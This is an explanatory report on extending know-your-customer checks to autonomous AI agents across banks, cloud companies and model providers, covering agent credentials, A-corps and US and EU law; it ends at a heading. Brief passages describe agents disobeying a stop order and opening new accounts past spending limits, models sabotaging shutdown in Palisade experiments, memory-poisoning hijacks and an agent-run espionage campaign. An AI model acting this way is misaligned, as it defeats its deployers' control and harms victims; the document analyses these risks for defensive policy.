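# Know-your-customer checks for autonomous AI agents in finance, cloud computing and model access

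## Identity checks at banks, clouds and model providers, and the proposal to extend them to agents

In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a business identifies its customers, verifies what they say about themselves, judges how risky they are and monitors what they do afterwards. The law requires banks to run these checks, mainly to stop money laundering and to keep people under sanctions out of the financial system. Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to AI models run lighter checks, mostly by choice.

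The checks all assume that the customer is a person, or an organisation that acts through people. That assumption is less reliable for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can act on outside services, for example by paying a supplier or renting a server. The payments industry has started using the term "know your agent" (KYA) for similar checks on the software itself, covering who is behind it, what it is allowed to do and how it behaves. In March 2026, a group of researchers who study AI-driven cyber attacks proposed that banks, cloud companies and model providers should all adapt their checks to agents, and make them stricter when more money moves or the model is better at hacking.

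### How a bank comes to know a company

Suppose a small firm that makes desk lamps and has two owners applies for a bank account. The first step is identification, in which the bank asks for the firm's registered name, address, registration or tax number, and the name of whoever is filling in the form. The second is verification, in which the bank compares those answers with evidence the applicant could not easily have invented. It looks the firm up in the company register and checks a passport against the face of the person holding it.

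That leaves open who is behind the firm, since anyone can register a company and put a friend's name on the papers. So the bank asks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even through other companies. US rules count anyone who owns at least a quarter of the shares, and also require the name of one person who runs the business. Identifying these people can take a minute for a firm with two local owners, but weeks for one owned through a holding company in one country and a trust in another, which is why criminals like such structures.

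The bank also asks what the account is for. The lamp maker expects to make about forty payments a month, nearly all to the same dozen suppliers of metal, glass and wiring, and few of them above $5,000. The bank uses this expected activity to help set the firm's risk rating. It then monitors the account for as long as it stays open, comparing actual payments with expected ones. If the lamp maker began to send round sums at night to a month-old company abroad, the bank's software would raise an alert and an employee would look into it. If the explanation did not satisfy the employee, the bank would report its suspicion to the national authority that collects such reports. In most countries, the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

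Agents fit badly into this routine at two points. Identification and verification happen mostly when the account opens, so they establish who signed up but reveal little about who or what gives the instructions later. Monitoring relies on expectations of how a business staffed by people behaves, so an agent that orders at four in the morning because a supplier has just cut its prices looks unusual even though it has done nothing wrong. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports the same concern from two industry leaders at a banking conference, who said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

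### What clouds and model providers ask for

The lamp maker also runs a web shop on servers it rents from a cloud company, and it pays a model provider to use an AI model. Businesses usually access such a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers.

Opening these two accounts is much quicker than opening the one at the bank. According to the March 2026 proposal, even the major cloud companies do little more than basic verification for billing. They check a payment card or bank account and, for larger business accounts, company details such as a tax or VAT number. This establishes whether someone will pay the bill, but not who the customer is, who owns the firm or what it intends to do with the machines. Some model providers now require a government identity document before giving access to their most capable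 models, and the US Commerce Department proposed an identity rule for cloud companies in 2024, but the usual requirement is still a means of payment.

A payment card is some evidence of a customer's identity, because a bank once identified the cardholder. The cloud company is in effect relying on that bank's KYC. This fails when the card is stolen or is a prepaid card bought with cash. The cloud company also usually learns from the bank only that the payment went through.

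### The agent and the parties around it

Suppose the lamp maker now hands its purchasing to an agent. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, opens with a similar case, in which a business has an agent query suppliers, compare prices and issue purchase orders. The lamp maker's agent does all that, pays the invoices from the firm's account, and rents extra servers in December, when traffic to the web shop triples.

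The lamp maker is the agent's deployer, the person or organisation that starts an agent and on whose behalf it acts. A developer is an organisation that built the model or the agent software. The purchasing agent has two developers, the software company that sells it and the AI company whose model it runs on. The bank, the cloud company and the model provider are platforms, the businesses that an agent deals with and that would have to carry out any checks. A company can have two of these roles. The AI company is a developer because it built the model, and a platform because the agent calls its API for every decision. If the lamp maker had written the agent itself, it would be both developer and deployer.

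It pays to keep the roles apart, because each party sees a different part of what the agent does. The software company knows its code but not what this particular customer told the agent to buy. The owners know what they asked for, though perhaps not which version of the model is running this week. The bank has a file on the lamp maker and, when a payment order arrives, a valid login. From those two things it cannot tell whether an owner or an agent sent the order, what limits the owners set, or whether someone has altered the software since they set them. (Lawyers dispute who counts as the customer in some of these arrangements. In this example it is the lamp maker.)

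*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, lists what a firm should know about an agent, and most of the list falls into these gaps. It includes who owns or operates the agent, which model or software version it uses, which accounts it can draw on, which services it may contact and how much value it may transfer. It also includes the logs the agent keeps, the rules for passing a decision up to a human, and how to withdraw the agent's authority. The paper also calls for continuous monitoring, since agents may update, swap tools, switch model providers or meet new trading partners. A company rarely changes owners and has to file papers when it does, but an update can turn the purchasing agent into materially different software overnight without the lamp maker's owners noticing.

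### Agents that already spend money

Consumers have had agents of this kind since the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched its Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them on 2 December to those paying $20, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot works inside ChatGPT and can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In June, Visa built its payment network into ChatGPT so that an agent could complete a purchase at potentially any merchant that takes Visa, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had retired its earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, in March, after it made too many errors and charged merchants a fee they disliked.

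Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse, an agent that appeared on 8 September and runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud. A separate "Sentinel" agent runs alongside it and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe. At the million or more businesses that accept Link, Muse uses a payment method the customer has saved in the wallet. Elsewhere, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. In either case, the customer approves the total in the chat, and Muse has no access to the underlying card details.

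These products differ from the lamp maker's agent in two ways. First, they do not always work. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* describes a launch-week trial in which Muse struggled with all three of the basic errands it was given. Its reasoning was fine, but connecting the apps was laborious and the checkout did not go through. This was only one outlet's test, and such early faults tend to get fixed.

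The other difference, the approval step, matters more for identity checks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as one that holds means of payment, plans and executes transactions, and deals with outside systems, all without a human approving each transaction. It calls software that waits for a human to confirm a "co-pilot system". By that definition, Muse is a co-pilot when it buys something. A person whom a bank has already identified looks at the sum and agrees to it, so the old KYC still roughly works. The lamp maker's agent places forty orders a month and nobody looks at them one by one, so the bank can know who the owners are without knowing who decided on a payment.

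Payment companies have started to work on that gap. *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026) quoted Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, on what a financial institution would have to ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Ant's payments arm announced in September that it was working with Mastercard and Visa on a framework by which card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces could recognise one another's trusted agents. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reported that by November Visa, the payment-software firms BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit Kinexys were running pilots of know-your-agent controls. Bian said that institutions need to know their agents much better than their customers. Ant stands to gain from selling the tools for this, but a note from the International Monetary Fund, also cited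 by Gordon, gives independent support for the point. It observed that an agent may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, whereas payment systems rely on predictable rules and clear accountability.

### The March 2026 proposal

The industry is interested in KYA mostly because of fraud and disputed purchases. The March 2026 proposal instead addresses AI systems that could run hacking campaigns on their own for weeks or months, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or better. It treats identity checks as one way to hinder such systems. The checks belong to the last of four layers of defence, after slowing the systems' spread, hardening their targets and detecting them.

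In this argument, computing power is an agent's most important need, because an agent cannot run without it and a large operation needs a great many computers. Money comes second, chiefly as a way to buy computing. Access to a model provider's API comes last, because an attacker who has a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without anyone's permission. Such an attacker may still need a provider if the freely available models are not good enough for the job, or if the operation needs a strong model to get going before it can pay for its own machines. The operation may also run a modest model for routine work and buy answers from a better one for the hard parts, such as writing a new exploit.

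Banks, clouds and model providers are therefore places where someone could say no. They cannot do that at present, on this account, because they designed their procedures to verify human identity, thinly in the case of computing and more thoroughly but unevenly in finance. The recommendation is that new procedures should do three things:

- verify the identity of the agent's deployer;
- detect whether anyone has tampered with the agent;
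- confirm that the agent is operating in its deployer's interest.

The checks would be stricter when the stakes are higher, as measured in finance by transaction volume and, for model access, by how capable the model is at cyber attack. The lamp maker's agent, which pays small invoices and uses a model to compare prices, would face light checks. Checks would be considerably stricter for an agent that moved millions or sought access to a model able to break into hardened networks. The recommendation includes no such measure for rented computing, which is odd because, according to the argument, computing is the one thing these agents cannot do without.

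Under the proposal, financial firms could let only certified or registered agents open accounts or move sums above a threshold, and could apply the same rule when an agent converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Legislation could extend such duties to decentralised platforms, including those that use stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that track the value of a currency. The researchers expect many of those platforms to evade the rules, but they hope that the larger ones will comply and that a big operation would need them because the money is concentrated there. Model providers would check more than a customer's payment card, be able to cut a customer off at once, and watch for systematic probing of a model's capabilities, bulk automated requests and signs of stolen logins. Cloud companies would respond in steps, suspending an account or slowing its chips on early suspicion and cutting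 the power only on strong evidence of a major risk.

The main precedent is a September 2025 espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which agents built on Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work against about thirty targets. Anthropic detected the campaign within roughly ten days, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. This is decent evidence that a provider can notice and stop hostile use, but weaker evidence for identity checks, because the attackers already had accounts and Anthropic detected them through their behaviour.

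The researchers describe many of their countermeasures as largely theoretical or untested, especially against the most capable systems, and offer their examples as illustrations. They also concede that computing may stop being a bottleneck if it becomes cheap and plentiful, or if agents need less of it. The recommendation covers the three checks in a single sentence and doesn't explain how a platform would perform them. Banks have decades of practice at verifying a deployer's identity, at least when the deployer is a company like the lamp maker, but almost none at telling whether someone has tampered with a customer's software or whose interest that software serves.

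### Three checks and three dangers

The recommendation does not state which danger each check is for, but readers can infer this from the proposal's account of what can go wrong. The proposal describes a hacking agent as a tool that a state or criminal uses to attack a target, but also as something that could become a threat itself if its operator loses control. That could happen because an adversary manipulates the agent's inputs, messages or memory, or because the agent departs from its operator's goals without outside interference. Each of these dangers has a smaller-scale equivalent at the lamp maker.

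A criminal could register a sham lamp company in someone else's name and use its "purchasing agent" to rent servers for attacking hospitals. A check for tampering would find nothing because nobody has altered the agent. A check of whose interest the agent serves would also find nothing, since it serves its deployer. Only the identity check can help against a malicious deployer, by exposing the borrowed name or showing that the true one is on a sanctions list. A criminal with a clean record who signs up under a real name would pass, but the police would then know whom to look for.

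Verifying a firm's owners does not reveal that its agent has been hijacked. For example, a thief could get into the memory of an agent used by a real firm with honest owners and replace a glass supplier's bank details with another account. The agent would then pay the next invoice to the thief. The bank's checks would not prevent this, however careful they were, because the owners are who they claim to be. The tampering check is meant to catch the change to the agent.

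In the remaining case, the deployer is genuine, nobody has broken in, and the software is just as the developer shipped it. The deployer told the agent to keep its web shop running through December whatever happened, and the agent followed that instruction literally. When it reached the spending limit on one cloud account, it opened another, and it kept renting computing capacity after the deployer told it to stop. Of the three checks, only the one on whether the agent is acting in its deployer's interest might flag this agent, which its deployer no longer controls.

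| Danger | Identity check | Tampering check | Interest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious deployer | Can expose a false name, or leave a true one on record | Finds nothing | Finds nothing: the agent does what its deployer wants |
| Hijacked agent | Finds nothing: the deployer is genuine | Can reveal the change | Might notice the harm |
| Agent its deployer no longer controls | Finds nothing: the deployer is genuine | Finds nothing: nobody changed the agent | Might notice the departure from what the deployer wants |

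The interest check covers two rows of the table, so a platform that could do it perfectly would have little use for a separate tampering check. In practice, the tampering check is easier, because a platform or developer with a record of what the agent should be can compare the agent with it. To judge interest, the bank would need to know what the lamp maker's owners want, including wishes they never wrote down, and it cannot learn that from forty ordinary-looking payments a month.

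The proposal also lists a way to lose control that the table does not cover, in which many agents interact and small errors compound even though every agent works as designed. If ten thousand small firms ran the same purchasing agent, and a rumour of a copper shortage led every copy to order wire in the same minute, each agent could pass all three checks while the market seized up.

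## Who the customer is when an agent transacts

The lamp maker is an easy case because one firm started the agent, owns the money and receives the goods. When different parties fill those roles, a bank has to decide which of them is the customer before it can identify anyone. *SoK* finds no clear answer in current rules and warns that criminals could exploit this by passing money through chains of agents until nobody can tell who ultimately owns it.

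### Five candidates

The customer could be the agent, its deployer, the end user it serves, its developer, or the company that hosts its wallet (the account or software that holds its money or the keys to it). The choice determines whom the bank identifies and who is held responsible if the agent breaks the rules.

| Customer | Whom the bank identifies | Who answers for a breach | Main difficulty |
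|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The software, by some kind of serial number | Nobody, unless the law lets agents own assets | Agents are hard to tell apart |
| Deployer | The person or firm that set the agent running | The deployer | The deployer may be spending other people's money |
| End user | Each person the agent serves | The user, even for errors the user could not prevent | One agent may serve thousands of people |
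| Developer | The company that built the agent | The developer, for every client's payments | Its name reveals nothing about who ordered a payment |
| Wallet host | The company that runs the wallet | The host | Some hosts have no control over the money |

Most proposals treat the deployer as the customer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* leaves legal accountability with the party the agent acts for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for registering AI systems, would make every customer's agent traceable to that customer as the "responsible legal person". A business could then refuse a request the customer never authorised, or refer it back to them. The customer would get a verifiable record of what the agent did in their name, which would help them dispute an order.

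*SoK* divides the work instead. The deployer would prove its identity when it sets the agent running, and the host, the company operating the infrastructure, would watch for money laundering and file the reports. The running agent would have no duties, since it is only an automated process. This division is sensible because it gives each job to someone able to do it, but it needs a host that can see and stop the payments, and there may not be one. Wang (2025), in *Regulating Cryptocurrency Non-Custodial Service Providers Through the Bank Secrecy Act*, explains that the Act, the main US law against money laundering, cannot make companies monitor payments or report suspicious ones if they supply cryptocurrency wallets without ever taking custody of the money. If an agent keeps its own keys in such a wallet, nobody is left to monitor its payments and file reports.

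### Why an agent is hard to count

Giving each agent a number and opening a file on it is difficult. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary household that asks its AI to speed up the internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper models to inspect nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheaper models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the route.

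The lamp maker could have the same trouble in routine business. Suppose its agent starts twelve copies of itself to query twelve suppliers, and eleven have stopped running by noon. A bank that gave each copy a customer number would have twelve customers, most of which lasted three hours. If the bank gave the number to the underlying model instead, the lamp maker would share a file with every other firm using that model. Some systems may run far more than twelve agents at once. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to a hundred sub-agents on one task, according to its developer.

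Some of the copies may work with models from other companies, so that no single copy or model makes the final decision. Over a year, the software company may replace the agent's model, its instructions and most of its memory, and there is no agreed point at which it becomes a different agent. Someone who copies the agent can take the model alone, the model with its instructions, or everything including the memory, and two complete copies have equal claims to be the original. Inspecting the model does not settle these questions, because researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

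Arbel and colleagues separate two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it, much as KYC connects a payment to a person. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own stable goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and do not mind which of them gets caught, Anna will confess to everything and give Betty her savings. A bank that closed the account of one copy of an AI agent would face this same problem if another copy with the same goal had an account elsewhere.

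There is a little evidence that this question matters in practice. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Those models resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This may mean that some models treat a surviving copy as a continuation of themselves, though the more dramatic wording could also explain the difference.

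A bank mostly needs thin identity, because its legal duty is to find a person. Arbel and colleagues want both thin and thick identity, because an owner who cannot foresee or supervise an agent's decisions will not prevent much harm, even if that owner is easy to find.

### A company for agents to run

One proposal is to register companies rather than agents. An algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", is a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners would have to disclose who they are, which many US states do not require of limited liability companies. A change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with land.

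When the lamp maker set up its A-corp, it would give a managing agent a secret digital key that lets whoever holds it act for the A-corp. The manager could also issue narrower permissions, so that one copy may only look at prices while another may spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with the key or these permissions as the act of the A-corp alone. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not argue this about a copy, because the copy would have no separate legal existence.

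A national registry would list each A-corp's number, its owners and the public keys that match its private keys. It could also record limits, for example that a particular agent may commit the company to no more than $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A bank receiving a payment order would check the signature against the registry, and Arbel and colleagues expect this check to take less than a third of a second. An order above the agent's limit would fail, as a card payment above the card's limit does. Existing state company registries could keep these records. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed partly by software.

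Because some businesses would prefer not to ask, Arbel and colleagues want the law to place duties on both sides. Any agent taking economically significant actions would have to work through a registered A-corp and present its credentials, and businesses would have to check them. People buying things for themselves would face no new checks. A business that skipped the check might share liability for the harm, and presenting a false credential could be a crime. In ordinary dealings, the business would know which A-corp it was dealing with but not necessarily who owned it, much as a shop accepts a card without investigating the cardholder. That might be enough for a glass supplier, but a bank would still need the owners' names, so the A-corp would add to the bank's existing checks on companies.

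A lighter version would apply only in high-risk fields. Arbel and colleagues mention finance, health care and critical infrastructure, activities such as driving in which agents inevitably affect strangers, and industries where one side of a deal knows far more than the other. Because finance is included, this version may be less light than it sounds. The lamp maker's agent could compare glass prices without registering, but it would need an A-corp as soon as it paid an invoice through a bank.

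All of this provides thin identity, while thick identity is supposed to come from the AI's dependence on the company's funds. An AI that runs an A-corp needs those funds to pursue its goals and to pay for the computing it runs on, so it has reason to share its key only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would lose their assets and disappear. Each survivor would behave like a single agent with steady goals, and fines would influence it. This is the most speculative part of the proposal. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but they have not tested whether A-corps would organise themselves in this way.

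### Objections to the A-corp

One objection is that fines work on people because people fear losing money, and software fears nothing. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't need fear, only the ability to pursue goals and adjust when one way of reaching them gets worse, as today's agents already do when a tool fails or a computer is slow. This is a good answer for agents that learn of the penalty and plan far enough ahead to account for it, but it helps little with an agent that breaks a rule by mistake.

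A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to turn against people, and that running a company would help it get them sooner. The reply is that such an AI would seek resources anyway, less visibly without A-corps. Courts can confiscate what an A-corp owns, and other A-corps that profit from an orderly economy would have reason to resist a rogue one. But confiscation comes after the harm, and an AI planning one very large attack might not need its assets afterwards.

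If A-corps succeed, AI systems could also manage much of the economy and leave people with little power. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the profits of automation might go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and voters could ban them from critical sectors. This assumes voters would keep their power over companies that had become very rich.

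The hardest problem for identity checks is limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour as a default. A criminal could put $500 into an A-corp, use it for a fraud and abandon it. Arbel and colleagues point out that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or exists to hide a fraud, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly help criminals. Arbel and colleagues respond that disclosed ownership makes it hard for criminals to hide behind A-corps, and that control over access to US markets and computing would discourage owners from registering in lax countries. However, they do not explain how the registry would confirm that the named owner is the real one. Someone who can open a bank account in another person's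 name could register an A-corp the same way.

### Agents with their own wallets under US and EU law

Under present US rules, an agent cannot be the customer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General definitions*, which apply to the Bank Secrecy Act rules, define an "established customer" as a person with an account, or a person whose name, address and tax or passport number the institution keeps on file and relies on. A "person" can be an individual, a corporation, a partnership, a trust, an estate or one of several other kinds of body. The list does not include AI agents, but it ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities", so an A-corp would count as a person if a legislature created one.

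A money transmitter must also be a person, so an agent cannot be one, but its deployer can. The deployer is a money transmitter if it accepts money, or a substitute for it, from one person and passes it on to another person or place. Suppose the lamp maker's agent holds $20,000 in stablecoins in its own wallet and pays the firm's suppliers. The lamp maker is not a money transmitter, because it is spending its own money. It probably would be one if it started a side business in which the agent collected stablecoins from other workshops and paid their bills.

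There are exceptions for firms that move money only as an integral part of selling other goods or services, and for payment processors that work through a clearing system by agreement with the seller. Whether an exception applies depends on the facts of the case. *SoK* suggests that agents making transactions at scale could amount to unregistered money services businesses, the wider category that includes money transmitters, but a large volume of payments does not make a firm spending its own money a transmitter. State laws are separate, and how they apply to agents is unsettled, according to *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an overview by the law firm Fenwick.

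The US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, drew a similar line for virtual currency in 2013. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that FinCEN's guidance treats exchangers and administrators as money transmitters but leaves out ordinary users. Regulation has therefore mostly applied at the perimeter, where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The paper places an agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly "inside that perimeter, not at its edge". If such an agent spends only its deployer's money, the deployer is a user and the duties fall on whichever exchange eventually cashes out the coins, so being inside the perimeter does not by itself make the agent regulated.

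The position changes when someone runs a service for others. In 2019 FinCEN classed mixers, which hide where coins came from, as money transmitters, and US prosecutors relied on this in their case over the mixer Tornado Cash. According to Allen and colleagues, the argument in that case depended more on the work of keeping the service running than on who wrote the code. By that reasoning, a developer who only publishes an agent would be less exposed than a company that runs it for paying clients. If the agent itself set up and ran such a service, it would be unclear who the operator was.

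The EU requires crypto-asset service providers to hold a licence under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation. *SoK* reads this as covering platforms that host agents' crypto wallets. The regulation concerns businesses that serve clients professionally, so a deployer whose agent spends the deployer's own tokens should not need a licence. A deployer that held or transferred tokens for clients might well need one. *SoK* similarly uses guidance from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, to place the duties on the infrastructure operator, but concedes that the definition only "arguably" reaches that far. The argument is weakest for a host that never controls the wallet's keys.

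### Four hard cases

If the lamp maker's agent hires copies of itself as sub-agents, the lamp maker remains the customer, and an A-corp's keys would show which copy had permission to do what. The customer is harder to identify when the agent hires a freight company's agent, which then pays a trucking firm. If that agent pays from the lamp maker's account, the bank's customer is still the lamp maker. If the freight company takes the lamp maker's money and pays the trucking firm itself, the freight company is its own bank's customer. The money transmitter rules probably wouldn't cover the freight company, because the payment is part of arranging transport. The bank has to trace where the money comes from and who authorized the payment, and the number of agents in between matters much less.

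If the lamp maker sells its agent to a furniture firm, the bank account doesn't transfer, so the furniture firm has to open its own. A wallet can transfer with the agent without any bank being told. Under the A-corp proposal, the sale would not take effect until the registry recorded it, and a bank could check the new owner when that happened. But the lamp maker might have kept a copy of the agent and its key, so the registry would also need to replace the key. A buyer might also want the A-corp mainly for its clean history, just as criminals sometimes buy old shell companies for theirs.

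In another case, a travel company's agent books trips for 5,000 users. "Deployer" could mean either the company, which set the agent running, or the users, for whom it acts. The source of the money is a better guide to who the customer is. If the company buys the tickets itself and sells them on, the company is the customer. If users connect their own bank accounts, each remains the customer of their own bank, which needs evidence of what that user authorised. If the company holds users' balances and pays whatever bills they choose, it may be a money transmitter and have to identify the users itself. An A-corp in the company's name would not reveal which of the 5,000 users had asked for a payment.

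A deployer may die while the agent's wallet still holds money. US rules count an estate as a person, so an executor can take over a bank account. But if only the agent controls the wallet, the executor may have a legal right to the money and no key, and the agent can keep paying for its own servers until the money runs out. A similar problem arises when a company dissolves. Its property may pass to creditors, former owners or the state, but none of them can move the coins. An A-corp would at least leave creditors something to sue, although the registry would keep listing the dead owner until someone reported the death. If the wallet holds a major stablecoin, the issuer may be able to stop the spending. Allen and colleagues note that the issuers Circle and Tether can freeze their tokens, and do so when sanctions require it. Someone would first have to tell the issuer which wallet belonged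 to the dead deployer.

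## Tying an agent to the person or company that deployed it

The dead deployer's wallet would be much easier to trace if the agent had attached proof of its deployer's identity to every payment. The proof can be a credential, a digitally signed statement that a platform can check without contacting the issuer each time. Credentials are one way to verify who deployed an agent, which is the first check in the March 2026 proposal. The cryptography is old and reliable, and browsers use much the same method to confirm that a website is genuine. The harder questions are who should issue credentials and how much an issuer should find out about a deployer before issuing one.

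### How the signatures link up

A public-key signature uses two matching numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that the message has not changed since.

To give its purchasing agent a credential, the lamp maker goes to an issuer, such as a bank, a public agency or a specialist company. The issuer verifies the firm and signs a credential recording that a particular public key belongs to the firm. The lamp maker then creates a separate key pair for the agent. One of the owners uses the firm's private key to sign a second credential, which authorises the agent to use its own key to act for the firm until 31 December. This credential can also contain a mandate, which records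 what the agent may do and how much it may spend. The agent then signs each request with its own key and attaches both credentials.

The agent never needs the firm's private key. If the agent's own key leaks, the owners can cancel its credential and sign a new one without going back to the issuer.

Suppose that on 3 November the agent asks a payment firm to send $3,200 to a glass supplier. The payment firm makes seven checks:

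1. It checks the signature on the request against the agent's public key. The check fails if someone changed the supplier's account number on the way, or if the sender doesn't have the agent's private key.
2. It checks the time on the request and a random number that the agent generates for each one. Someone who copied the request and sent it again, to have the invoice paid twice, would fail because the payment firm has already seen that number.
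3. It checks the lamp maker's signature on the agent's credential. This catches an agent that has a working key pair but no authority from the lamp maker.
4. It checks the issuer's signature on the lamp maker's credential. This catches a fraudster who created a key pair and put the lamp maker's name on it.
5. It looks for the issuer on its own list of trusted issuers. Otherwise the fraudster could invent an issuer too.
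6. It checks the expiry dates on both credentials, which stops an agent that the firm replaced last year and forgot to shut down.
7. It checks whether anyone has revoked either credential. This catches one that is still in date but that the owners cancelled last Tuesday, when somebody stole a laptop with the agent's key on it.

The payment firm would then compare the payment with the mandate as part of judging whether the agent serves its deployer's interest. None of the seven checks would catch the thief who changed the glass supplier's bank details in the agent's memory, because the agent would sign the altered details with the correct key.

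### Why revocation is slow

The payment firm can do the first six checks using what came with the request and what it already has on file. To check for revocation, it needs recent information from the lamp maker or the issuer. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), estimates the time and computing power this takes. A platform can check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has recent keys and revocation records stored, but needs several seconds if it has to fetch them all. At 28 million consumer purchases a day, roughly the number of everyday US transactions that agents handle in the paper's scenario, the checks would take less than one server's capacity with stored records, but thousands of servers if everything had to be fetched each time.

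Platforms will therefore store the records and refresh them at intervals, and a revoked credential will keep working until the next refresh. If the payment firm refreshes on the hour and the lamp maker revokes a stolen key at 10:05, the thief can use it for another 55 minutes, with software that can send several requests a second. GLEIF does not say who should set the interval or who should bear the losses that occur before the next refresh.

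The paper also warns that for very small payments between agents, checking could cost as much as the payment itself. This seems right only for tiny sums. If a server costs $10 a day, a five-second check costs about six hundredths of a cent. Payments over x402, a protocol for paying software services, averaged about 39 cents on one network in May 2026. A delay of several seconds would probably be a bigger problem than the cost.

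Deployers can avoid most of this by signing credentials that expire after ten minutes, so a thief can use a stolen one only briefly. But the deployer's private key must then be available all day to sign replacements, and that key is more valuable to a thief than the agent's.

### From agent IDs to signed delegation

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to an agent's more important outputs, such as purchases. The identifier would link each action to the agent, its user and the companies that built and ran it. A regulator who received reports of an agent running a financial scam could use the identifier to find the company hosting the agent and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

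In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) then worked out what would make such an identifier trustworthy. Each running copy of an AI system would have its own ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number linked to its maintenance history. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the platform, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, digital signatures protect against forgery, and binding the ID to each output makes it hard to reuse with another agent. The platform must also trust whoever wrote the ID, a question that Chan and colleagues set aside.

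Chan and colleagues would also link a sub-agent's ID to that of the agent that created it. Police investigating scam calls by several sub-agents could then follow the links back to one agent and its user. However, a user could break a link by copying the text of an old session into a new one. The researchers recommended only limited experiments with IDs and thought that agents without one should still be able to use services.

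In their design, the company that runs the AI system writes the ID. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, added a signature from the user. They adapted OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with their account from another. The agent presents three signed records, called tokens. The user's login provider issues the first, which identifies the user, and the second describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out the agent's permissions. It also includes an expiry date or an address where a platform can check whether it has been revoked.

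This design has the advantage that many websites already handle such logins. But a login may depend only on an email account, in which case the agent can be traced only to an email address whose owner nobody has verified.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded in a November update that it was too early to tell whether such frameworks would be effective or practical at scale. According to GLEIF, Visa's scheme has been handling real purchases since December 2025. GLEIF's own scheme for agents is still a proposal.

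### GLEIF's mandate credential

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies a company anywhere in the world. GLEIF runs the system, and a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees it. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) turns the code into a credential. GLEIF approves the issuers, which vouch for companies, and a further credential links a company to a named officer, such as its chief financial officer.

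The working paper proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential at the end of this chain. The officer would sign it for the agent's key and specify which kinds of action and which counterparties are allowed, any spending limits, and how long the credential is valid. In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount. The agent attaches the whole chain to each payment instruction, and the payment firm checks the signatures, the revocation status and the limits before it pays. The agent does not need the company's account passwords, because the payment firm keeps its own payment credentials. Each action leaves a signed record for use in disputes.

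The chain identifies the company and the officer who authorised the agent, which is far more than a cloud company learns from a payment card, but it does not show who owns the company. In the same paper, GLEIF treats beneficial ownership and sanctions screening as data that an agent would buy from registries and credit bureaus. GLEIF also lists an unsolved problem, which is how to show that the agent now running is the one the officer approved.

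It is also unclear whether an agent could sign the credentials of its sub-agents or an owner would have to. If the lamp maker's agent made twelve copies of itself, requiring an owner to sign for all twelve would preserve human control but remove much of the benefit of having an agent. If the agent could sign, anyone who hijacked it could authorise more agents.

The paper does not represent GLEIF's official position. The credential has no agreed data format yet, and payment firms have no standard way to receive the credential. The lamp maker would probably need to get an identifier first, since these identifiers are most common among firms that trade securities and derivatives.

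### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

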